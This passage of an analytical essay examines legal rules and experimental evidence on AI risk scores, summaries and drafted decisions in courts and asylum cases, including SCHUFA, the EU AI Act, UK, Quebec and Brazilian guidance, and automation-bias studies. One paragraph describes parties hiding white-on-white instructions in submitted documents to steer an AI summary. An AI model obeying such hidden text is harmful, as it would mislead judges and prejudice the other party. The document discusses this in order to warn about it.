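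On a literal reading, an authority could avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each output. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar way around the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but not the factors used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that the companies receiving its scores made the actual decisions.

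The German court hearing OQ's case saw that this division of work could leave her without protection. The lender had made the decision but could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, claimed not to have decided anything. The German court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The court was concerned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by describing the score as a mere "preparatory act" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). It noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". According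 to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*, the ruling treats Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it. The case then returned to the German court, which had to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

After the ruling, whether a tool counts as advisory depends on how heavily the human decision-maker relies on its output, not just on whether a human makes the final decision. If caseworkers nearly always followed a machine's recommendations to refuse asylum, a claimant could argue that the recommendation was the real decision.

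The argument would extend SCHUFA, which concerned credit scores and private contracts. Another problem is that a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that caseworkers failed to check the recommendations.

The ruling is even harder to apply to summaries. Mariam's summary led her caseworker to refuse the claim, but it did not propose an outcome. A court would have to read the word "decision" very broadly to include a summary, even one that in practice determined the result.

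### The AI Act's list and its exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI tools by their purpose. Uses it lists as high-risk are lawful but subject to strict requirements. As CEPEJ notes in its guidelines, the list includes tools intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. It also covers tools that help public authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence. Software that drafted a criminal sentence or an asylum refusal would ordinarily fit these descriptions.

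One of the Act's recitals also states that AI may support judges but that humans must make the final decision. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles. They help courts interpret those articles but do not impose duties of their own. The binding requirements for high-risk tools include record-keeping and human oversight, and Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias.

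A tool on the list is exempt from these requirements if it meets two conditions. It must pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of several limited tasks. One is work that only prepares for an assessment on the list, and the recitals give examples such as indexing, searching and translating documents. Another is improving the result of work a person has already finished, such as tidying the language of a document. The provider judges whether its tool qualifies and must document that judgement.

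This exemption could probably cover a program that translates Mariam's documents, though a bad translation might still harm her. A program that summarises her interview is a harder case. Its supplier could reasonably call summarising preparation, because somebody else makes the decision afterwards. But if the summary leads a caseworker to refuse her claim, it has materially influenced the outcome, and on that reading the exemption should not apply. However, the supplier makes this judgement before anyone has used the tool on a real case, when it may sincerely expect caseworkers to read the transcript as well.

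Daniel's risk score could not qualify for the exemption, because the Act treats any listed tool that profiles people as high-risk. The Act also bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

Courts and asylum authorities in the EU do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. These were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, claimants who object to an automated refusal must rely mainly on data protection law and the ordinary rules of asylum procedure.

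### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The AI Act does not bind the Home Office or British courts. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new articles. Under these, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The government brought the new articles into force in February 2026. The 2025 Act also made similar changes to the rules for criminal justice bodies.

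The new definition deals more directly than the original Article 22 with officials who approve an output without considering it. Such an official has taken part in the decision, but hardly in a meaningful way. The statute does not specify how much the official must read, or whether they must do so before seeing the machine's proposal. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

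In other respects the Act is more permissive. It generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as the person receives information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, and these would cover Mariam's claim because she fears persecution for her political activity.

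British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice gave it after the United Kingdom had left the EU. They could still reach a similar result by interpreting what counts as "meaningful" human involvement, since a caseworker who nearly always accepts a recommendation without looking at anything that could contradict it adds little to the decision.

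### What judges in England and Wales may do

Statutes on automated decisions don't cover most of the work judges do at their desks. Guidance to judges covers some of what they omit, including which documents to read and which tasks not to give to software.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to judges in England and Wales, tribunal judges, and their clerks and assistants. It is dated 8 October 2025, although UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) gives the date as 31 October. The judiciary's website still listed the October 2025 guidance in late August 2026.

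The guidance allows judges to use AI for summarising large bodies of text, as long as they take care that the summary is accurate, and for emails, memoranda and other administrative writing. It does not recommend AI for legal analysis, because current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". It does not expressly ban machine-drafted judgments, and it describes generative AI as a potentially useful secondary tool for judges who follow the guidance.

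The guidance's most demanding rule is that judges "must always read the underlying documents". A tribunal judge who did so would read Mariam's transcript and have a fair chance of noticing the visit to her sister's house. The rule would still be useful if the software improved, whereas the advice against using public chatbots for legal analysis depends on how poor they are at it now. But the rule binds only the judge. The guidance does not cover the Home Office caseworker who refused Mariam's claim.

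Judges do not generally have to disclose the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and the guidance makes no exception for AI. Mariam might therefore never learn that AI had summarised her evidence for the tribunal.

### The Council of Europe's guidelines

CEPEJ, by contrast, holds that the parties have a right to know which elements of a decision were produced with the help of generative AI. Under its guidelines, courts would also adopt the technology in stages, starting with administrative tasks, such as extracting names and dates from documents, and then moving on to standard procedural documents and routine orders. Software could propose drafts that incorporate the relevant case law only in the last stage, and only in highly standardised procedures with well-established precedents. CEPEJ suggests pilots in areas such as payment orders, small claims and standard administrative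 fines.

Sentencing and asylum differ from these examples because they affect fundamental rights or can deprive someone of liberty. For such cases, CEPEJ calls for full human judicial intervention and limits generative AI to technical support. This appears to rule out using AI to draft the reasons for Daniel's imprisonment or Mariam's return. But the guidelines also call for human-readable explanations of AI recommendations that affect liberty. These explanations would be unnecessary if courts never received such recommendations, so perhaps CEPEJ expects some courts to use them anyway.

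The guidelines are also meant to protect judges from pressure to agree with the AI. Its output is never binding, judges may opt out of receiving suggestions, and they do not have to give specific reasons for departing from one. CEPEJ advises against designing these tools to be as persuasive as possible.

The rule on reasons could remove one pressure to accept drafts, since a judge who had to write an extra page each time she rejected a draft would have an incentive to accept it. But the rule does nothing about a judge who accepts drafts too readily. Abrahamson's proposal in *Loomis* would help more with that problem, because it would make judges discuss a tool's weaknesses whether or not they agreed with it.

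### The Quebec guidelines of 2026

The strictest of these documents about drafting is a set of guidelines from Quebec, Canada. The Quebec Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Quebec and the province's municipal courts issued them jointly, as CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reported on 5 September. They apply only in Quebec. The Canadian Judicial Council has separate national guidelines, which also reserve decision-making to judges, according to Torys' *AI will not be judging you*.

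The heads of four courts signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, dated 31 August. Under the guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to analyse facts, assess credibility, determine the outcome or write the analytical parts of a decision, in whole or in part. The wording is firm, but the courts describe the guidelines as recommendations.

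Judges may use AI for some descriptive work, such as preparing a chronology from facts they have already identified, finding information in a specific document, or summarising testimony, provided the summary contains no interpretation or conclusion. The judge must check the result against the source, and may then include it in the descriptive part of a judgment if they take responsibility for it.

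The guidelines distinguish descriptive selection (reporting what someone said and in what order) from normative selection (deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible). Only the judge may perform normative selection.

The distinction is useful in principle, but a summary cannot respect it completely, because whoever shortens a transcript has to choose what matters. Mariam's summary contained no opinion about her credibility and no conclusion about her claim, so most readers would see it as purely descriptive. Yet omitting the visit was a choice about relevance. Checking the whole summary against the transcript is therefore the more important safeguard. The guidelines acknowledge that this may use up the time the tool saved, which was also Vos's objection to machine advice.

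In practice the permitted uses are even narrower. Judges should not give an AI tool confidential or identifiable data, notes on a current case, or draft judgments. According to CFJC Today, judges may have software correct or translate text they have written, except draft judgments. Much of the testimony in an asylum or criminal case would identify somebody, so a judge would have to remove names and other identifying details before asking for a summary.

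These restrictions reflect the current lack of a secure, court-approved tool. The Superior Court had allowed more in a sealed test environment. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) described a trial in which judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not to decide cases. According to the Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 volunteers, about 11 per cent of the court's judges, took part between December 2025 and March 2026.

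An approved tool might persuade the four courts to relax their rules on confidential data. It would be less likely to change their position on reasons for judgment, because they regard judging as an exclusively human act. They had also been warned in March, when La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited cases that did not exist.

The guidelines end with a checklist on anchoring. Judges use it to report whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its text as the starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier work. These questions are better than whether the judge considered the output or relied on it, because a judge can answer them from memory and someone else could check the answers against her notes. But the checklist is not binding, and judges may adapt or ignore it.

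### Brazil's mixture of permission and prohibition

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) regulates AI in the country's courts through its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The resolution is more open to AI drafting than the Quebec courts are. Its preamble accepts that generative AI may help produce judicial decisions, provided that its use is transparent and judges supervise, review and intervene. The resolution bars courts from using a system that prevents people from revising its results or makes users wholly dependent on them.

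The same resolution is much stricter than *Loomis* about risk scores. It forbids the use, in the reasoning of judicial decisions, of tools that evaluate people's traits or behaviour to predict reoffending. It also forbids tools that rank people by their behaviour, social situation or personality to assess how plausible their testimony or legal claims are. A Wisconsin judge may consider a COMPAS score that carries the proper warnings, but a Brazilian judge could not use one in the reasons for a sentence.

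The CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) classifies tools that help courts weigh evidence as high-risk. These tools remain lawful but need regular audits and continuous monitoring.

The documents differ most over reasons drafted by software, and less over the judge's responsibility for the final text.

| Guidance | Drafting by software | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|
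| England and Wales | No express ban on drafted reasons; legal analysis by public chatbots not recommended | Read the underlying documents and check the output |
| CEPEJ | Draft decisions only in highly standardised cases; technical support only where liberty or fundamental rights are at stake | Review all output and make every legal determination |
| Quebec | Descriptive passages only; no analytical reasons | Verify everything at the source and do all the reasoning |
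| Brazil | Help with producing decisions allowed | Supervise, review and intervene |

Several of these bodies also warn about hidden instructions in documents that the parties submit. A party could, for example, influence a summary or draft in its favour by adding white text on a white background, which a person cannot see but a language model will process. A judge who read the original could notice that the summary did not match the visible text, even without seeing the hidden words.

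### A draft signed after five minutes

Suppose Mariam appeals, and software drafts a decision dismissing her appeal. The judge reads the draft for five minutes and signs it unchanged. Whether the software had only an advisory role depends on which definition of that role applies and on what the judge did before opening the draft.

She passes the literal version of the "not solely automated" test, because she approved the draft and had the power to reject it. The British test is harder to pass because her involvement must be meaningful. If she had already reached a conclusion after reading the transcript and hearing Mariam give evidence, five minutes might be enough to confirm that the draft expressed it. Her involvement would be difficult to call meaningful if she had read only the draft. A court that extended the SCHUFA reasoning to this case would probably agree, since everything she knew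 would have come from the draft.

A judge who read only the draft should fail the "not determinative" test, because the draft alone settled the case. But she would probably pass the test as the Supreme Court of Wisconsin applied it. That court looked for other factors that independently supported the result, and the draft would supply them. It might cite Mariam's release without charge, the country notes on how the police treat former detainees, and the lack of any later contact with the authorities. The last would be false, but a court that read only the decision would not know. If challenged, the judge could also say that she would have reached the same result without the draft.

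Having an appeal court look for independent factors in the judge's reasons made more sense as a safeguard for COMPAS, which produced only a number and left the judge to supply the reasons. When software also writes the reasons, the factors the court finds there may be more of the software's output.

A rule that the judge must reason independently gives the clearest answer on whether a judge may sign an AI draft, but the answer varies between sets of guidance. Under the Quebec guidelines, the draft is unacceptable even if the judge had already decided the appeal, because software wrote the analytical reasons. The CEPEJ guidelines would probably exclude it too, since returning someone to persecution affects fundamental rights. In England, a judge who had read all the documents and formed her own view could sign the draft without clearly breaching the guidance, but a judge who had read only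 the draft would have broken the rule about underlying documents.

The signed decision would look the same in either case, so an appeal court could tell which had happened only from other evidence, such as the judge's notes from before she saw the draft or a record of which files she had opened. Quebec's optional checklist encourages judges to keep such records. In England, the judge would not generally have to mention the software, so Mariam's lawyer might have no reason to ask about it.

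## Experiments on scores and recommended outcomes

Experiments can show how a machine's output changes people's decisions, which an appeal court can rarely discover from a signed judgment. Researchers give two groups the same cases and show the output to only one group, or they ask people to decide before and after seeing it.

### Judges, lawyers and random numbers

Some striking evidence about legal professionals comes from experiments that involved no machine. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether a plainly meaningless number could change a criminal sentence.

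Englich's *Blind or Biased?* (2006) describes two of these experiments in detail. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and chose a sentence. Those who had seen the higher demand chose longer sentences.

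Because some participants might not have believed that the number was random, junior lawyers in the other experiment produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give one of the same two numbers. Although 79 per cent of the lawyers said that the demand was irrelevant to their decision, the average sentence was about eight months after the high throw and five after the low one. Judges took part only in the first experiment, though popular accounts sometimes say that they threw the dice.

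*Anchoring effect*, a chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment with experienced trial judges in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 34 or 12 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, roughly a third of the difference between the two demands. Englich adds that experience did not weaken the effect in these studies, though it did make judges more certain of their decisions.

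A program that proposes 14 months for Daniel gives the judge the same kind of number as a prosecutor does, so these experiments are a fair guide to how recommended outcomes affect judges. They may exaggerate how much a recommendation sways a judge, because participants in the shoplifting experiments had to compare the demand with their own view before sentencing. A judge who moves towards a machine's recommendation may also be learning something from it, which is impossible with a roll of the dice. Even so, the dice experiment is a reason to doubt assurances like the one Loomis's judge gave.

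A risk score may not anchor a sentence the way a proposed number of months does, because a 64 per cent chance of reoffending does not correspond to any number of months. But it can anchor an estimate of risk. In one experiment, researchers showed lay people the profiles of 40 real defendants with altered COMPAS scores, three points too low for one group of participants and three points too high for the other. The first group's own scores for the defendants averaged 3.9, and the second group's averaged 6.0.

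### Testing the Wisconsin warnings

In *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin expected written warnings to help judges give a COMPAS score its proper weight. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested that expectation in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (2021). They recruited 878 American lay people with jury experience and used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

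The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely each defendant was to reoffend, and how confident they felt, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying who would reoffend. One possible explanation is that bail is a yes-or-no decision, so someone who lowers an estimate from 70 to 65 per cent because of the warning may still refuse bail.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that putting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate such predictions are. In the main version, participants first decided without the score, which might have protected them from its influence. But the warnings still had no effect on bail decisions when participants saw the score from the start, as a judge reading a presentence report would.

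Participants did follow the machine's advice less when they learned the true outcomes, earned money for accuracy and also saw strong graphical warnings. But they mostly rejected it when it was closer to the truth. The warnings seem to have made them distrust the machine without helping them pick out the bad advice.

These results are evidence against the court's expectation, but they are not conclusive, because the participants were not judges and they made bail decisions, whereas *Loomis* concerned sentencing. Daniel's lawyer can also learn from the warnings which weaknesses of the score to raise in court, and an experiment on people deciding alone cannot test that use.

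### How often people change their minds

Two years before testing the warnings, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi measured how much machine advice changes people's predictions. For *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), they gave 103 American lay people short descriptions of fifty real defendants from Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They then saw a program's prediction, along with a note that the program was right 68 per cent of the time, and predicted again.

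Participants disagreed with the program in 1,458 of their 5,150 initial predictions, and after seeing its prediction they changed 340 of those, nearly a quarter, to follow it. They changed 390 predictions in all, or 7.6 per cent, but that rate probably understates the influence of the advice because the total includes 3,692 cases in which participants already agreed with the program and had no reason to change.

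Advice can also matter without changing a decision. Participants became more confident when the program agreed with them. If Daniel's judge has wrongly concluded that he is dangerous, a high score could make her less willing to listen to his lawyer. A count of changed decisions would not capture this effect.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to make participants use the advice better, with 20 people in each version of the experiment. Telling them after every case whether the defendant had reoffended made no discernible difference. Paying them for accurate predictions did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. An agency that judged its staff by how often they agreed with a tool might therefore get more agreement without better decisions.

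### Why the average can mislead

In the same experiment, seeing the advice raised average accuracy from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent, which looks like a small benefit and no harm. The published figures also allow a rough estimate of what happened when the program was wrong.

At 68 per cent accuracy, the program was correct for 34 of the 50 defendants and wrong for 16. The 103 participants therefore made 3,502 predictions about defendants the program got right and 1,648 about those it got wrong. Let R be the number of correct human predictions among the 3,502, and W the number among the 1,648.

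1. Before the advice, participants made about 3,100 correct predictions in all, so R + W = 3,100.
2. A participant agrees with the program by being right when it is right, or wrong when it is wrong. There were 3,692 agreements, so R + (1,648 − W) = 3,692.
3. Solving the two equations gives R = 2,572 and W = 528.
4. After the advice there were about 3,172 correct predictions and 3,982 agreements. The same calculation gives R = 2,753 and W = 419.

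| Cases | Predictions | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program right | 3,502 | 2,572 (73%) | 2,753 (79%) |
| Program wrong | 1,648 | 528 (32%) | 419 (25%) |
| All | 5,150 | 3,100 (60%) | 3,172 (62%) |

The small average gain is the net result of 181 more correct predictions where the program was right and 109 fewer where it was wrong. In the cases it got wrong, participants gave about a fifth fewer correct answers than they had alone. This loss is hard to see in the average because the program was right about twice as often as it was wrong. A more accurate program would make the loss even harder to see, since fewer cases would be affected.

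A correct decision in one asylum claim does not compensate a person whose claim the caseworker wrongly refused, though an official might reasonably accept this trade-off if all errors were equally bad and nobody could tell them apart. An authority that tests a tool needs to report separately how its staff perform when the tool is wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of people who assess tissue images, counts automation bias only when wrong advice turns a correct first judgment into an incorrect one. Counting every agreement with a wrong prediction would greatly overstate over-reliance, because participants had already made about 1,120 of the same mistakes as the program before they saw any advice.

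The result also depends on what counts as the correct answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that measured over-reliance on the same 27 images fell from 11.4 to 7.8 per cent when the researchers corrected the reference labels. Police records contain errors too. A defendant who commits another crime undetected appears in the data as someone who did not reoffend.

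### Race and selective use of advice

Before he criticised policies on human oversight, Green ran experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. Each participant assessed 25 real defendants, and a random group also saw a risk score.

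The score lowered participants' false positive rate from 17.7 to 14.8 per cent. This rate is the share of compliant defendants whom participants had expected to violate the terms of their release. The tool's own rate was 10.1 per cent, so participants would have done better on this measure by copying it. The few who said they had just followed the tool earned the highest rewards for accuracy.

To measure how strongly the score influenced people, Green and Chen used the formula I = (t − c) / (r − c), where c is the average estimate without the score, t is the average with it, and r is the score itself. If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30 per cent, the score is 50, and people who see it say 42, the score has moved them 12 of the 20 points between 30 and 50, so I is 0.6. The average in the experiment was 0.61.

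The score's influence was almost identical for Black and White defendants when it was lower than the unaided estimate. When it was higher, participants gave it more weight for Black defendants (an influence of 0.68) than for White defendants (0.54). The effect on their final estimates differed only slightly, however. Higher scores raised the estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants, a gap that was statistically significant in one analysis but not in another.

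Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30 per cent of predictions) than for White defendants (22 per cent). Green and Chen attribute this partly to earlier arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and were already included in the score. Daniel's judge could make the same mistake and count his four convictions twice if she sees a high score and then adds something for them.

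The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term *selective adherence* for following an algorithm's advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it does not. The results for higher scores fit this description, but the results for lower scores do not. If participants had relied on a stereotype, they should have resisted low scores for Black defendants, but they accepted them as readily as low scores for White defendants.

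Selective adherence matters when advice is not binding because the freedom to reject it is supposed to protect the person affected. A caseworker who distrusts claimants from one country might accept every recommendation to refuse them and question every recommendation to grant. Her overall rate of overrides could still look normal. A reviewer would notice this only by comparing her overrides across nationalities and recommended outcomes.

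Participants in this experiment were poor at assessing both their own accuracy and the tool's, and the more confident ones did slightly worse. But they could generally tell how strongly the score had influenced them, which gives more reason than the dice experiment did to believe a judge who says that a score made no difference. Still, the result shows only that people who relied more on the score tended to say so, and unlike judges, the participants had no decision to defend on appeal.

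In a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting risk scores for pretrial release and for loans. Almost every version made predictions more accurate, but no version led participants to rely more on the tool when it performed better, and racial bias persisted in all of them.

### Showing people that a tool is biased

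Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried telling people about the bias directly. They asked 48 American lay people to grant or refuse parole in eight cases without help, 16 with a machine recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers invented the recommendations and charts, and made exactly half of the recommendations right.

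Participants' accuracy was about 60 per cent in all three situations, so the recommendations do not seem to have changed average accuracy. When participants had no chart, they agreed with 59 per cent of the recommendations, half of which were wrong. By the method used in the worked example, they were right in about 68 per cent of cases when the recommendation was right and 51 per cent when it was wrong. The right recommendations raised accuracy about as much as the wrong ones lowered it. With the charts, participants agreed with 57 per cent of recommendations, which was not a significant change.

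Daish and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. The gap between each participant's accuracy on men and on women, for example, averaged 24 points when participants decided alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with both recommendations and charts.

The different numbers of cases make this conclusion doubtful. If a participant judges four men and four women, a single mistake can create a gap of 25 points, whereas one mistake has less effect over 32 cases. If participants had treated men and women identically and been right 60 per cent of the time, chance alone would have produced average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged this variation insignificant, but the gaps they report are no larger than chance would produce.

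With the charts, a larger share of the people whom participants refused parole had in fact reoffended. But that measure is unreliable when someone may refuse only one or two people out of eight. The experiment gives little reason to expect that a chart of COMPAS's bias would have protected Loomis better than the written warnings did.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that automation bias persists with newer tools. It reports that participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. CEPEJ's rule that judges need not give specific reasons for rejecting a suggestion is based on a similar idea.

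In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had supplied the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. Some workers only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

Workers who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through. But they also changed fewer figures that were already right, so their overall accuracy did not fall. The Safety Report mentions only the first effect. For a court, the two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious. If wrongly accepting advice does more harm than wrongly rejecting it, a rule that discourages judges from rejecting advice would be a bad one.

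Workers caught 82 per cent of misspelt or miscopied figures and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. A caseworker could similarly notice a wrong date in a recommendation to refuse Mariam but miss that it applies the wrong legal test. The caseworker would at least be trained in the law, whereas these workers had learned the rules minutes earlier.

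Bonuses for accuracy did not help, and workers who began with three wrong suggestions were no more careful afterwards. Workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more errors, but this is a correlation, and fewer than half of all the workers had answered the questions about their attitudes. Every worker saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better without them.

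### From online workers to judges

Except in the anchoring studies, the participants in these experiments were lay people who earned a few dollars or pounds and whose answers could not send anyone to prison, so a judge has more reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also did this, and the evidence of bias in those three was much weaker.

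This suggests that experiments on online workers overstate how much officials would defer to a machine. Yet the experienced judges in Englich's studies were just as prone to anchoring as junior lawyers. The two findings may be compatible, because experts have some protection from bad advice when they can check it against an established answer, and no such answer exists for how many months Daniel should serve.

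Working conditions could increase or reduce automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which having to answer to other people reduced it, and suggests that this matters for judges, who decide in public. The paper also cites research linking time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on machines. A caseworker who decides asylum claims in private, with a long queue of complicated files, could therefore be more prone to automation bias than a judge.

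The experiments on risk scores also left out much of what a human decision-maker is supposed to contribute. Participants read a short profile containing mostly the same facts that the tool had used, so they had almost none of the information that only the judge receives, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call U. They predicted less accurately than the tool, but this is weak evidence about how well a judge would predict if she knew that Daniel has moved away from his accomplice.

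Most of the tools were also simpler than those courts are now considering. They produced a number or a one-line prediction, without the written reasons a language model can add.

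## Experiments on machine-written drafts and summaries

A draft gives Daniel's judge reasons for a sentence, whereas a bare recommendation of 14 months leaves her to find her own. The draft could make her more careful, because she can check stated reasons but not a number alone, but it could also make a wrong sentence look right.

Researchers have studied drafts much less than risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document generation out of their review and focused on risk scores, whose forecasts are easier to check.

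### Explanations and opinionated assistants

Some experiments outside the courts suggest that written explanations make over-reliance worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which people accepted more wrong recommendations when the software's recommendations came with explanations. It also cites evidence that a language model's stated reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. Explanations appear to help more when they direct people to evidence they can check.

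A draft may also change the views of the person who works on it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 other people, and shifted the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards.

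The survey result is more worrying for courts. People might accept a suggested phrase just to save effort, but these writers' stated views also changed. If the same happened to judges, it would be another reason to doubt, as Oldfather does, that editing can replace writing. The participants, though, had no evidence to consider and no duty to be impartial, and a judge who has heard Mariam testify may be harder to influence.

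These studies do not compare the effect of written text with that of a number alone. To do that, researchers could give some judges only a recommendation and others the same recommendation with drafted reasons, make some of the recommendations wrong, and count how many wrong ones each group accepts.

### Early trials with law students

Earlier trials of AI tools for legal drafting and summaries mostly tested whether the tools saved time without making the work worse. Worledge and colleagues describe two such trials, published in 2024. In one, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting assignments and found that access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, made the students much faster but changed the quality of their work little or not at all.

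Nielsen and colleagues tested two ways of helping 206 law students read legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. When software highlighted passages in the complaint, the students finished 30 per cent faster with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone made them neither faster nor better.

One possible explanation is that highlights help people read the original, while a summary saves time only if they read less of it. Students who had a summary but still read the whole complaint would have saved no time.

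### How the Los Angeles tool checks its quotations

Worledge and colleagues built and tested a tool for reviewing default judgments in debt cases. A court can give a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6 per cent of debt claims, so court staff are often the only people who check the creditor's case. The Superior Court there sends staff up to 30,000 requests a year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

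These human checks already miss many problems. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10 per cent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 per cent needed amendment before judgment.

The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys on the tool, which they call the Default Assistant. It finds its evidence before it writes anything:

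1. Software converts the case file, on average about 55 pages, into text and stores it page by page.
2. For each requirement, the software retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
3. A language model picks out the quotations and tables it needs from those pages.
4. A matching program looks for each quotation in the original file, allowing for small differences in spacing and wording. It substitutes the file's exact words for the model's version and discards anything it cannot find.
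5. The model receives only the quotations that passed this check. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and writes a short explanation that cites them.

The reviewer can open each quotation on the page it came from. This design protects well against invented evidence. If a model made up a quotation about a third detention for Mariam, the matching program would not find it in the transcript and would discard it.

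The check does not establish that the model drew the right conclusion from a genuine quotation, or that it was given everything relevant. If the software failed to retrieve the page about the sister's house, the visit would be missing even if every later step worked correctly. Worledge and colleagues report that such failures were rare in the cases they used to develop the tool.

### What the trial found

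The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes with help from a court attorney. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and decided which of seven requirements each case met. Both groups had the case files and the same checklist. The researchers compared the students' answers with the majority view of three trained research assistants.

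The results are based on 204 evaluations in each group, 408 in total. Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would have produced 792, and the paper does not explain the difference.

With the tool, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points (6.0 per cent in relative terms), and students spent 25.9 per cent less time on each requirement. Both differences were statistically significant. The students did not become significantly more confident.

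| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
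| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that, for the date of last payment, students working alone missed 3 of 32 real defects and wrongly objected to 42 sound cases, while students with the tool missed 1 defect and wrongly objected to 23 sound cases.

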